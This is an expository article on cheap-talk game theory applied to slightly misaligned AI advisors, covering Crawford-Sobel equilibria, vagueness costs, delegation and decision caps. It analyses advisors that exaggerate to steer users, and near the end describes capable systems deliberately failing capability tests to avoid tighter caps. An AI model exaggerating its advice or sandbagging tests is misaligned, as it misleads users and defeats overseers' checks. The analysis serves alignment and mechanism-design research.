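# How much truthful information a slightly misaligned AI advisor will convey

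## The advice game and its terms

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that does not itself affect payoffs, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked. Suppose an AI system advises a user on how much of $100,000 to put into a small business. The system has read the business's accounts and found that the right amount for this user is $40,000. Its operator earns a commission on the sum invested but loses clients who invest far too much, and training has left the system steering towards sums about $5,000 above what suits the user. It ranks $45,000 above $40,000, and $40,000 well above $70,000 or nothing at all. The user cannot read the accounts and must rely on what the system says. How much of what it knows will the system convey to the user?

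Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the problem its standard form and found that a slightly biased advisor in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Some people who apply this result to AI conclude that a single biased advisor will always hold something back, so the remedy is to remove the bias or change the rules of the exchange. Others hope that competition among several advisors, or a debate between two, will bring out the whole truth even if every advisor is biased. Sceptics argue that language models make mistakes, share training data and may not play such games as the theory assumes, which weakens both conclusions.

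### The game step by step

There are two players, an advisor (the sender) and a principal (the receiver). First, a random draw fixes the state, written θ, which is the fact that matters for the decision. In the standard case θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely; in the investment example θ is 0.40, the right share of the $100,000. Second, the advisor sees θ and the principal does not. Third, the advisor sends a message. Fourth, the principal reads the message and chooses an action a, which is the share actually invested. The payoffs are then

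- principal: −(a − θ)²
- advisor: −(a − θ − b)²

The bias b is the gap between the action the advisor wants and the action the principal would want if fully informed. In the example, b is 0.05. Both players know b, the payoffs, and how likely each state was before the draw.

Both payoffs are losses, so zero is the best either player can do. If the user invests 0.40, the user loses nothing and the advisor loses 0.05², or 0.0025. If the user invests 0.45, the user loses 0.0025 and the advisor loses nothing. If the user invests 0.70, the user loses 0.09 and the advisor loses 0.0625. The players disagree about small adjustments but agree that large errors are bad, and that agreement makes useful advice possible. When b is zero, their interests coincide. At the other extreme, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that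 every equilibrium then gives the players the same payoffs as silence would. Squared losses are used here for convenience, and Crawford and Sobel's model covers a wider class of preferences.

Neither player's payoff depends directly on the message, so the advisor faces no penalty for sending a false one. The advisor can send any message in any state. Wolitzky shows that any equilibrium with an elaborate language has an equivalent in which the advisor just recommends an action, so in a single round of advice a long memorandum can achieve no more than a recommendation like "invest $45,000".

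### Equilibrium, babbling and full revelation

An equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and beliefs for the principal that meet three conditions. In every state, the advisor sends a message that serves it at least as well as any other, given how the principal will respond. After every message, the principal takes the best action given its beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the advisor's strategy by Bayes' rule for every message the advisor sends. With squared losses, the principal's best action is the average value of θ given the message.

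There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the advisor's messages are unrelated to the state and the principal ignores them, choosing a = 1/2 every time. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, because the principal can learn nothing from the messages and the advisor cannot influence a principal who ignores them. Babbling is an equilibrium even when b is zero, so a failure to communicate does not by itself prove a conflict of interest. Reinforcement learning, in which algorithms learn by trial and error from rewards, has its own version of babbling, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes as a channel that the agents ignore.

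The opposite extreme is full revelation, in which the principal learns θ exactly and chooses a = θ. This is an equilibrium when b is zero, but not when b is positive and the range of states is continuous, because if the principal believed every report, an advisor with b = 0.05 would report 0.45 when the truth was 0.40.

Full revelation can survive a small bias if the states are far enough apart. Wolitzky's example has four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the advisor sees 0 and reports it truthfully, the action is 3/16 lower than it wants. If it claims 1/4 instead, the action is only 1/16 too high, so it lies. With a bias of 1/8 or less, the false claim would overshoot by at least as much as the truth falls short, and honest reporting would be an equilibrium. The spacing therefore matters when interpreting computer simulations, which need a finite list of states. *Cheap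 Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) uses six states spaced 0.2 apart, and full revelation remains possible in its game until the bias reaches about 0.1.

Full revelation also differs from honesty, because the theory is about what the principal can work out from a message, whether or not the message is literally true. An advisor who always adds 0.05 to the true figure makes a false statement every time, but a principal who knows the habit can subtract 0.05 and recover θ exactly. (The habit is not an equilibrium, because if the principal subtracts 0.05, the advisor does better by adding more.) An advisor who says only that the right sum is "somewhere under half" may be perfectly truthful and convey much less.

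### Three measures of informativeness

The simplest measure is the number of cells. If the advisor's reports divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the principal learns only which one contains θ, each interval is a cell. The count depends on how many different actions the messages lead to, not on their wording. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in this game, treats two phrases as one message if they lead to the same action over the same interval.

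Residual variance is the principal's expected squared error after hearing the advice and, unlike a count of cells, it takes their sizes into account. With no information it is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the cells have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, it is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all cells. The principal's expected loss equals the residual variance, and the advisor's equals the residual variance plus b². The bias adds only a constant because a principal with correct beliefs makes errors that average out to zero, so the advisor cannot push the action upwards on average. Before the advisor sees the state θ, both players therefore prefer the more informative equilibrium. Once the advisor has seen θ, however, it is tempted to distort that particular report.

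The third measure, mutual information, is the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the state. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For reports that name a cell, the mutual information is the sum of −ℓ log₂ ℓ over the cells.

| What the advisor reports | Cells | Residual variance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 | 0 |
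| Whether θ is above 0.50 | 2 | 0.0208 | 1 |
| Whether θ is above 0.26 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.83 |
| Which tenth of the range θ is in | 10 | 0.0008 | 3.32 |
| θ exactly | no limit | 0 | no limit |

In the investment example, the typical error (the square root of the residual variance) is about $29,000 with no advice, $14,000 when the advisor says which half of the range contains the right sum, and $19,000 when the advisor says only whether it is above or below $26,000.

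Mutual information and residual variance can disagree widely. If the advisor reports only whether θ lies in the middle half of the range or in the two outer quarters, the report carries one full bit, but the principal's best guess is 1/2 either way, so the residual variance stays the same. The measures disagree less for equilibrium reports in this game, where cells are intervals, but the choice of scale still matters. Exact knowledge of a continuous state would take infinitely many bits, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort θ into 20 equal bins and divide the mutual information by its maximum (4.32 bits), which puts babbling at 0 and full revelation at 1. On that scale, telling the principal which half θ is in scores 0.23. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) instead measures informativeness by payoffs, as a share of the surplus that full revelation would generate.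 The same message removes three quarters of the squared error that babbling leaves, so it scores 0.75 on a payoff scale that starts from babbling. A claim that an advisor conveys "most" of what it knows is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

### Cheap talk, evidence and persuasion

Two related models each change one feature of the game. In disclosure, the advisor can withhold information but cannot lie, because its statements come with proof. In persuasion (or Bayesian persuasion), statements need no proof, but the advisor commits to a reporting rule before it sees the state, and the principal knows the rule. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives "persuasion" as a name for games of verifiable disclosure, but more recent work generally reserves the word for models with commitment.

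A yes-or-no decision shows how cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion differ. A project is good with probability one third, the principal will invest only if the chance that it is good is at least one half, and the advisor wants the investment either way. Under cheap talk the advisor conveys no information, because it would use any persuasive words for good and bad projects alike. Under disclosure the principal learns the truth, because the advisor proves that a good project is good and its silence therefore reveals a bad one. Under persuasion the advisor does best with a rule that recommends every good project and half of the bad ones. A recommended project is then good with probability exactly one half, so the principal invests two times in three. The rule persuades the principal only because the advisor is committed to it. Without that commitment, the advisor would recommend the other bad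 projects too.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) presents a game of this kind that varies the advisor's degree of commitment. The advisor announces a rule and, with some probability, can secretly change it after learning the state. If it can always change the rule, the game is cheap talk when messages are unverifiable and disclosure when they are verifiable. If it never can, the outcome is persuasion. More commitment therefore increases the amount of information conveyed when messages are unverifiable and reduces it when they are verifiable, until the amounts are equal at full commitment.

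Hasani Balyani and colleagues model AI advice as cheap talk because a language model answers after it has seen the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. An advisor that learns from rewards as Calvano and colleagues' algorithm does still gives cheap talk, even if its weights, and so its reporting rule, do not change between one user's question and the next. The algorithm occasionally tries an unusual message and records the payoff. The principal cannot tell such a trial from the algorithm's normal behaviour and responds as before, so the payoffs never reflect how the principal would respond to an openly announced change of rule. The algorithm also adjusts its messages for each state separately, ignoring how a change in one state affects its credibility in the others. This argument is weaker for a developer who designs a reporting policy deliberately,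 publishes it and lets auditors test it, because that comes close to commitment. Where the user can run the code or open the cited document, the advice is at least partly evidence.

### What it means for an AI system to be biased

The game assumes only that the advisor behaves as if it wanted a = θ + b, whether or not it has desires or any sense of its own interest. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) argues for modelling AI systems this way because training and fine-tuning lead a system to act as though it were maximizing implicit preferences, which may differ from the user's.

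The difference can arise in several ways. A seller's assistant may optimise for purchases and a recommender system for engagement, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues add a platform assistant whose training target is correlated with user welfare but not identical to it. Calvano and colleagues use the example of a rental platform such as Airbnb that suggests daily prices to hosts. The learning algorithm in their model keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of state and message, favours the messages with the highest estimates, and updates an entry after each response from the decision maker. If the payoff fed into the table peaks at an action slightly above the decision maker's optimum, the algorithm fully meets the model's definition of bias, even though it only averages numbers.

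The bias b is a less accurate model of an advisor's tendency to please. Immorlica and colleagues describe a chatbot whose training rewards how helpful it seems during the conversation. Such a chatbot may overemphasize surprising features of a product because surprising advice seems more useful. They construct a numerical example in which a rational user gains nothing from the chatbot even though every statement it makes is accurate. The chatbot's reward depends on the conversation and the state, not on what the user does afterward, so this is not strictly cheap talk, where messages affect payoffs only through the principal's action. The bias b better describes systems whose reward depends on the user's decision, such as a purchase or an accepted price.

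Experimenters can also assign a bias by instruction. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tell the language model the state, the value of b and the payoff rule, and then ask for a message. This sets b exactly, which no field study could do, but it doesn't show whether the model's message depends on the stated payoffs or on patterns learned in training. The standard game is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because it assumes that the principal knows the size and direction of the advisor's bias, and a user of a commercial assistant rarely knows either.

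## Why a small bias makes advice vague

In the investment example, the user cannot recover the right sum just by discounting the advisor's figures. If the user subtracts k from every report, the advisor does best to report θ + b + k. The exaggeration always exceeds the correction by b, so when the state is continuous, any bias above zero rules out exact reporting.

Crawford and Sobel worked out what advice is possible when the advisor is biased. The case for applying their result to AI advisors is that its assumptions are so favorable to the advisors and their users. The principal is perfectly rational and knows the advisor's bias exactly. The advisor makes no mistakes, has no wish to do harm and can write messages of any length and precision. The advice is still vague, because the principal has no reason to believe a precise statement that the advisor would also have made if the true state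 were slightly lower.

### Why advice comes in ranges

The advice can lead to only a limited number of actions, because any two of them must be at least 2b apart. Suppose that in some equilibrium the principal sometimes takes action u and sometimes a higher action v. With squared losses, the advisor prefers u to v only if its ideal action, θ + b, is no higher than the midpoint (u + v)/2. Every state θ that leads to u therefore satisfies θ ≤ (u + v)/2 − b. The principal's action u is the average of those states, so u ≤ (u + v)/2 − b, which rearranges to v − u ≥ 2b.

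Any two actions that the advice can lead to are therefore at least 2b apart. With b = 0.05, at most eleven such actions fit between 0 and 1, and the advisor cannot get the user to choose anything in between. The same comparison shows why the reports describe intervals. If the advisor prefers the lower of two actions in one state, it also prefers it in every lower state, so the states that lead to a given action form an interval.

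The result holds well beyond uniform states and squared losses. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates the theorem for any smooth distribution of θ on the range, provided that each player has a single best action in each state, that this action rises with the state, and that the advisor's best action is always above the principal's. The number of cells then has a maximum, and there is at least one equilibrium with each number of cells from one (babbling) up to that maximum. Almost forty years after the original proof, *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) showed with a counterexample that some of the proof's statements were wrong, but confirmed the theorem with a valid proof.

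### How long the cells are

For a uniform state and squared losses, the exact cells follow from a second derivation. Take a boundary t between two cells, the lower of length ℓ and the upper of length ℓ′. The principal responds to each report with the midpoint of the cell, so the two actions are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. An advisor who sees exactly t must be indifferent between them, since otherwise an advisor in a state just beside t would gain by sending the other message. Its ideal action is t + b, so the two distances to compare are

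- down to the lower action: ℓ/2 + b
- up to the higher action: ℓ′/2 − b

Setting them equal gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b. Each cell is 4b longer than the one below it.

The lengths must add up to 1. If the first cell has length ℓ₁, then N cells have a total length of Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), and therefore

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

The smallest cell has positive width only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. The largest N that satisfies this condition is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. Two cells require b to be below 1/4, so babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is 1/4 or more.

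At that point the players still have plenty in common. If θ is 0.10 and b is 0.25, the principal wants 0.10 and the advisor wants 0.35, and both would much rather see 0.20 than 0.80. They cannot put this agreement to use, because wherever the principal drew a line between low and high states, an advisor in a state just below the line would gain by claiming to be above it. (If the user simply let the advisor decide, the expected loss would be b², or 0.0625, against 0.0833 when the user ignores it.)

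### A bias of 0.04 in full

Suppose the advisor's bias is $4,000 on the $100,000 scale, so that b = 0.04. At most four cells are possible, because 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96 is below 1 and 2 × 0.04 × 5 × 4 = 1.6 is above it. The first cell has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later cell is longer than the one before by 4b = 0.16, so the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The cuts are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the principal responds to the four reports with 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755.

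At the cut of 0.18, the advisor's ideal action is 0.22. The advisor is indifferent between the actions on either side, 0.095 and 0.345, because each is 0.125 away from that ideal. The advisor is also indifferent at the cut of 0.51, where the ideal action is 0.55 and the actions on either side, 0.345 and 0.755, are each 0.205 away.

If the right sum is $40,000, the advisor reports "between $18,000 and $51,000" and the user invests $34,500, which is $9,500 less than the $44,000 the advisor wants. If the advisor claimed instead that the right sum was above $51,000, the user would invest $75,500, which is $31,500 more than the advisor wants. The advisor reports the true range because the higher one would lead to an investment further from its ideal.

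This also explains why an upward-biased advisor is vaguest about high states. Suppose all cells were the same length. In a state θ on a boundary, the two neighbouring actions would be equally far from θ, but the advisor's ideal action is a little above θ, so it would always choose the higher message. To remove this incentive, the upper action must be further from θ, which requires a longer upper cell. The same is true at every boundary, so each cell is longer than the one below it. A recommendation to invest almost nothing is precise and credible, since an advisor who wanted more money invested would have no reason to make it unless it were true. A recommendation to invest a lot covers nearly half the range. The pattern is reversed for an advisor biased downwards.

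With the original bias of $5,000, there are only three cells, divided at about $13,300 and $46,700. A user whose right sum is $40,000 learns only that it lies in the middle cell, and so invests $30,000. That is $10,000 too little, even though the advisor is biased toward investing $5,000 too much. Averaged over all possible right sums, such errors cancel out.

### What the vagueness costs

The residual variance is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the cells. To derive a formula for it, write each length as the average length 1/N plus a deviation of 4b for every step away from the middle cell. The deviations and their cubes sum to zero, and only their squares remain, which leaves

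residual variance = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is the error that would remain if all N cells were equally long. The other term is the error added because their lengths differ.

| Bias b | Cells | Cuts | Residual variance | b/3 | Typical error on $100,000 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | $5,700 | 2.55 |
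| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 | $11,500 | 1.53 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0267 | $16,200 | 1.01 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 | 0.0400 | $18,800 | 0.83 |

The cuts and residual variances agree with the exact values that Hasani Balyani and colleagues compare their language models against, though the models reveal far more than those values imply. The bits and typical errors follow from their definitions.

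A bias of $1,000 makes advice vague enough to leave the user with a typical error of $5,700, several times the bias itself. The vagueness also increases the advisor's expected loss. At b = 0.04, that loss is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if the principal could learn θ exactly.

The number of cells is a poor guide to these losses. At b = 0.04, the shortest of the four cells has length 0.01, so the advisor sends the message for that cell one time in a hundred. A three-cell equilibrium also exists at this bias, and its residual variance is only slightly higher, at 0.0135 instead of 0.0132. When the bias rises to 1/24 (about 0.042), the first cell shrinks to nothing and the maximum number of cells falls from four to three, but the loss does not jump. At b = 0.08, the three cells carry slightly more than one bit but leave a larger error than a report of which half of the range contains θ, because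 most of the probability falls in one long cell.

### Very small biases

Three approximations describe what happens as b approaches zero, and each has a short derivation.

The number of cells is the largest N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. When b is small, N is large, so N(N − 1) is close to N² and N is close to 1/√(2b).

Putting this value into the formula for the residual variance makes 1/(12N²) approximately b/6. The loss from unequal cells is also approximately b/6, so the total loss is about b/3. It is exactly b/3 at the biases where the number of cells changes (1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on) and at most 14 percent lower between them. Since babbling leaves a squared error of 1/12, the share of that error that remains after the advice is roughly 4b, or 4 percent for a bias of 0.01.

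The number of bits the advice conveys depends on the cell lengths. When b is small, the nth boundary is at about 2bn² and the cell there is about 4bn long, so the cell that contains θ is about √(8bθ) long. The mutual information is the average of −log₂ of that length over all θ, which comes to ½·log₂(e/(8b)), where e ≈ 2.718. At b = 0.01 this approximation gives 2.54 bits, and the exact figure is 2.55. Halving the bias adds half a bit. To gain one bit, or to halve the typical error, a developer would have to cut the bias to a quarter of its size.

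With a bias of $10 on the $100,000 scale, the advisor can distinguish 71 ranges, which removes more than 99.9 percent of the principal's squared error. The typical error is still about $580, or 58 times the bias, and the longest range is about $2,800 wide. This advice will seem nearly perfect to someone who cares about average squared losses, but someone who needs a figure to the nearest $100 will not get it, even though the advisor knows it and has almost no reason to hide it.

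Advice can also approach full information outside the uniform case. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium converges to full transmission as the players' preferences come to coincide. *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game* (2014) established almost full revelation for Crawford and Sobel's general model. A single biased advisor always holds something back in these games, but the amount can be arbitrarily small if the bias is small enough.

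### When the bias varies with the state

A commission on every dollar biases the advice upwards by about the same amount in every state. Other incentives bias it more in some states than in others, and the states are rarely all equally likely. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) handles both complications when the bias is small. Dilmé writes the bias in state θ as β·s(θ), where β is its overall size and s(θ) describes how it varies across states. He then defines the coarseness c(θ) as the limit, as β goes to zero, of the squared length of the cell containing θ divided by β.

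The rule for uniform states follows from the cell recursion. If one cell has length ℓ and the next has length ℓ + 4b, the squared length grows by about 8bℓ over a distance of ℓ, that is, by 8b per unit of θ. In Dilmé's notation,

c′(θ) = 8s(θ)

Cells get longer as θ rises where the advisor's preferred action is higher than the principal's, and shorter where it is lower. Each player's expected loss from vagueness is approximately β times the average of c(θ)/12. For a constant upward bias, c(θ) is 8θ, and the loss is b/3 as before.

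When the states are not equally likely, the rule becomes

c′(θ) = 8[s(θ) − c(θ)·f′(θ)/(12f(θ))]

where f is the probability density. If high states are the likelier ones, the principal's best action within each cell is above the midpoint, which brings it closer to what an upward-biased advisor wants. The subtracted term measures that shift. With the density 2θ, for example, the coarseness works out at 4.8θ instead of 8θ, so the cells are about 23 percent shorter. If low states are likelier, the principal leans the other way and the cells are longer.

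Dilmé calls the one state with zero coarseness the communicable state. For an advisor that always wants more, it is the lowest state. Advice gets vaguer with distance from the communicable state, so the effect of reducing the bias depends on where in the range a developer reduces it. With a constant upward bias and a state uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the formula implies that halving the bias for states below 1/2 lowers the expected loss by three eighths, while halving it for states above 1/2 lowers the loss by only one eighth. Correcting the low states helps more because it also shortens every cell above them. (The formula needs a continuous bias, so the change has to fade in over a short stretch near 1/2.)

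The communicable state can also lie inside the range. Suppose an investment advisor exaggerates in both directions, wanting less than the right sum when that sum is below $50,000 and more when it is above. The communicable state is then $50,000, where the two sides agree, and the advice gets vaguer towards the extremes. When the bias is downward at the bottom of the range and upward at the top, as it is here, equilibria exist with any number of cells, however large. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, credits the proof to Sidartha Gordon.

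Suppose instead that the advisor is overcautious and pulls every recommendation towards $50,000. The disagreement in each state is as large as with the exaggerating advisor, but the pattern of vagueness is reversed. Cells lengthen up to $50,000, because the bias below that sum is upward, and shorten beyond it, so the advice is vaguest around $50,000, the only sum on which the players agree completely. The formula gives an expected loss of β/18 for the overcautious advisor, whose bias is β(1/2 − θ), and β/36 for the exaggerating advisor, whose bias is β(θ − 1/2).

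The overcautious case is also the one where reducing the advisor's bias can make its advice worse. Suppose a developer leaves the bias for low sums alone and cuts the bias for high sums to a tenth of what it was. Cells still lengthen up to $50,000. Above that, they used to shorten because the advisor was biased downwards. With most of that bias gone, they stay almost as long as they are around $50,000. The expected loss rises by 22.5 percent for both the advisor and the user. Dilmé's example is a central bank that wants markets to react less strongly to the state of the economy than they would choose to. If a new governor is as biased as the old one about low states but less biased about high ones, the bank's announcements about high states become less precise.

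He also proves that reducing the bias by the same proportion in every state always helps, and that any reduction helps if the bias points in the same direction in every state. The second result applies to a sales assistant that always wants a larger purchase. Partial corrections are risky for systems that lean towards a middle value.

### When nearly identical aims are not enough

The small-bias results assume smooth losses, so that a slight overshoot is nearly as bad as an equally slight undershoot. Without that assumption, advice can be imprecise even when the players nearly agree on the best action. Spector (2002), in *Failure of communication despite close preferences*, showed that in one class of games communication can fail between players with very close preferences. Dilmé (2018), in *Skewed Information Transmission*, traced a failure of this kind to a difference in how the players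 weigh errors.

In a simple version of the model, the state is uniform and both players want a = θ. The user's loss equals the size of the error in either direction. The advisor's loss is the same when the user invests too little, but half as large when the user invests too much. At a boundary between two cells, the advisor is therefore indifferent between the two actions only if the upper one is twice as far away as the lower one. This makes each cell twice as long as the one below it, so the top cell covers at least half the range, however many cells there are.

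Full revelation is still an equilibrium of this game if the bias is exactly zero and the advisor observes θ perfectly. It is no longer an equilibrium if the advisor's observation is slightly noisy or the advisor has a slight bias of the kind Dilmé considers. The only remaining equilibria are close to those with doubling cells. Even with infinitely many cells, the residual variance is about 0.012, equivalent to a bias of $3,600 in the standard game. Dilmé later showed in *Communication between unbiased agents* (2023) that, in general, communication approaches full transmission as the number of messages grows if and only if both players have the same relative preference for avoiding small upward versus downward errors.

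A training objective that penalizes overestimates at one fixed rate and underestimates at another has the kink that causes this problem. A developer who checked only whether the system and the user wanted the same action would find no bias.

### When the states are far enough apart

The classical result has an exception, which Wolitzky's four-state example illustrated. In general, full revelation is an equilibrium if the possible states are at least 2b apart. The advisor then gains nothing by claiming the next state up, because that would overshoot its ideal by at least b, while the truth falls short by exactly b.

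Chen and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1. For any bias below 1/4, the advisor can reveal the state completely. The game also has a babbling equilibrium, and one in which the advisor reveals whether the state is 0 but does not distinguish between 1/2 and 1. With a continuous state, by contrast, an advisor whose bias is just below 1/4 can divide the states into at most two cells.

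Many questions people ask an advisor have only a few distinct answers, such as which of three treatments to choose, and a modest bias need not reduce the information conveyed in these cases. Rounding a continuous quantity helps less. If the advisor knows the right investment to the dollar, neighbouring values are $1 apart, so it can convey everything it knows only if its bias is 50 cents or less.

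The advice would be better if the advisor knew less. Suppose it could find out only which tenth of the range contains the right sum. It would then distinguish ten possible states, $10,000 apart, and with a bias of $5,000 it could report the state truthfully, leaving a residual variance of 0.0008. An advisor with the same bias that knows the exact sum conveys only one of three ranges and leaves a residual variance of 0.0159, about nineteen times as much. The better-informed advisor gives worse advice because it can see opportunities to exaggerate slightly and would take them.

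### Which equilibrium the figures describe

All the losses and cell counts given so far for the standard game are for the equilibrium with the most cells. At b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with one, two and three cells, and the theory alone does not exclude any of them. The figures therefore show the most information a biased advisor would convey. This strengthens the pessimistic conclusion, since some information is lost even if the players coordinate on the most informative equilibrium.

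Theorists usually treat the most informative equilibrium as the prediction. Antíc and Persico observe that applied papers tend to justify this on the grounds that, before the advisor learns the state, it is the best equilibrium for both players. That ranking needs a regularity condition, known as Condition M. Once the first cell is fixed, the advisor's indifference at each boundary determines the next cell. Condition M requires that lengthening the first cell always moves every later boundary up. According to Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), the condition implies that there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of cells, that both players' expected payoffs rise with that number, and that a larger bias lowers the maximum number of cells. The uniform case with squared losses satisfies the condition. For squared losses, Szalay showed that the equilibrium with each number of cells is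 also unique under a wide family of other distributions, including the truncated normal.

Chen and colleagues are not persuaded by the argument from joint advantage, because the advisor chooses its message after seeing the state, and by then it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. At b = 0.04, an advisor who sees θ = 0.46 wants an action of 0.50, which is the action under babbling, while the four-cell equilibrium leads to 0.345. They also point out that the name "most informative" is slightly misleading. Moving from three cells to four shifts the old cuts from about 0.173 and 0.507 to 0.18 and 0.51, so the four-cell report does not simply add detail to the three-cell one.

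Their alternative is a test they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if an advisor in the lowest state would not want to prove its state, even if it could. With b = 0.04, an advisor in the lowest state, θ = 0, wants an action of 0.04. Proving its state would lead to an action of 0, which is 0.04 too low. In the four-cell equilibrium the action is 0.005, which is only 0.035 too low, so the equilibrium passes. In the three-cell equilibrium the action is about 0.087, which is 0.047 too high, so the advisor would rather prove its state and the equilibrium fails. Babbling fails by a much larger margin. Under Condition M, only the equilibrium with the most cells passes.

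Chen and colleagues support the test by changing the game slightly. In one variant, there is a small chance that the advisor tells the truth regardless of its interests and a small chance that the principal believes whatever the advisor says. In another, the advisor incurs a small penalty for lying. As these chances or penalties shrink to zero, the equilibria of the altered games (within a class where higher states lead to higher messages) can approach only cheap-talk equilibria that pass the test. Trained AI systems plausibly have some tendency towards literal honesty, so variants like these may describe them better than the original game does.

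*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) provides more recent support, assuming that both players use monotonic strategies. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly discarding dominated strategies (those that another strategy matches or beats, whatever the other player does) leaves a single equilibrium, which is informative. Players who keep adjusting to each other's latest behaviour also converge to it.

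## What one advisor can convey under other rules

The vagueness described so far arises when the advisor speaks once, its message doesn't directly affect its payoff, and the principal then does whatever seems best. Much of this vagueness arises because the principal is free to correct any figure it hears. If the principal can give up some of that freedom, or if exaggerating lowers the advisor's payoff, a single biased advisor may be enough. Some rule changes help a great deal when the bias is small, while others hardly help.

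### Letting the advisor decide

Under delegation, the advisor makes the decision itself. It chooses a = θ + b in every state, so the principal's loss is b². In the investment example, the advisor always invests $5,000 too much, so it invests $45,000 when the right sum is $40,000. With plain talk, the typical error at this bias is about $12,600. Delegation's advantage relative to talk grows as the bias shrinks, because the loss from talk is about b/3 and the loss from delegation is b². At b = 0.01, the loss is 0.0033 from talk and 0.0001 from delegation.

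Delegation uses all of the advisor's knowledge. A user who sees the advisor invest $45,000 can work out that the right sum was $40,000. The advisor has no reason to hide this, because the user can no longer act on it.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform case with squared losses, delegation is better whenever plain talk could convey anything, which requires b below 1/4. Delegation is also better than ignoring the advisor until b reaches about 0.29. The principal's uncertainty matters because the loss from delegating is b² however much the principal already knows. If the user knows that the right sum is between $35,000 and $45,000, investing $40,000 without advice leaves a typical error of $2,900,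 which is better than handing the decision to an advisor that always overshoots by $5,000.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. He also identified cases in which the principal does best to delegate to an intermediary. In the uniform case, an intermediary with a bias between the principal's and the advisor's helps only if the advisor's bias b is above 1/6. With b = 0.25, for example, an intermediary with a bias of 1/6 gets fairly good advice, because the advisor is only 1/12 more biased than the intermediary. The principal then loses 0.028 from the vagueness of the advice and 0.028 from the intermediary's bias, a total of 0.056, which is slightly less than the 0.0625 lost by delegating to the advisor.

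The main objection to delegation is that the principal has to be sure the bias is small. A principal who keeps the decision can always ignore the advice, which limits the expected loss to 1/12 however biased the advisor is, but delegation has no such limit. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that if the bias is uncertain, the expected loss from delegating is the square of the bias's mean plus its variance. If the bias has a 99 percent chance of being $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of being $50,000, the expected loss is 26 times what it would be if the bias were certain to be $1,000.

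### Limiting the decisions

A principal can reduce this danger by limiting in advance which decisions the advisor may make. For a known upward bias, the best limit is a cap at 1 − b, which is $95,000 in the investment example. The cap takes effect when the right sum is above $90,000, and a user who knew only that would choose $95,000. The cap reduces the expected loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3. The improvement is small at b = 0.05, from 0.0025 to 0.0023, but larger at b = 0.25, from 0.0625 to 0.0417.

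Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no binding rule without payments does better, even if the rule can choose decisions by lottery. A lottery could deter exaggeration by making high reports riskier for the advisor. But the rule would have to impose that risk in every higher state, and in this game the risk always harms the principal more than the lower decisions help.

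Caps resemble the permissions that developers grant to AI systems based on capability tests. Bergemann and colleagues consider a developer who knows how bias varies with capability but has to rely on tests to find out how capable a system is. A system can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its capability. If more capable systems are less biased, the developer wants to give them looser caps, so no system gains by failing on purpose, and the developer does as well as if it knew each system's capability. If more capable systems are more biased, the developer wants to give them tighter caps, but those systems would underperform on the tests to avoid the tighter caps. The developer then does no better with tests than with a single cap for all systems.

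Li and Li (2013) study a weaker commitment, in which the principal rules out some decisions beforehand but still chooses among the rest after hearing the report. Suppose the user commits to investing only in multiples of $10,000. An advisor with a bias of $5,000 then rounds the right sum up to the next multiple. If the right sum is $33,000, the advisor's preferred sum is $38,000, so it recommends $40,000. The user infers that the right sum is between $30,000 and $40,000 and would rather invest $35,000, but the commitment rules that out. Since $30,000 is no better than $40,000, the user follows the recommendation.

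The advisor now distinguishes ten ranges instead of three. The typical error is about $5,800, which is close to the $5,000 under delegation and less than half the error from plain talk. (With steps of 2b, the expected loss is 4b²/3.) In return, the user has to accept investments it knows are slightly too high. Li and Li show that, in general, every decision in the best restricted set leans towards the advisor's preference.

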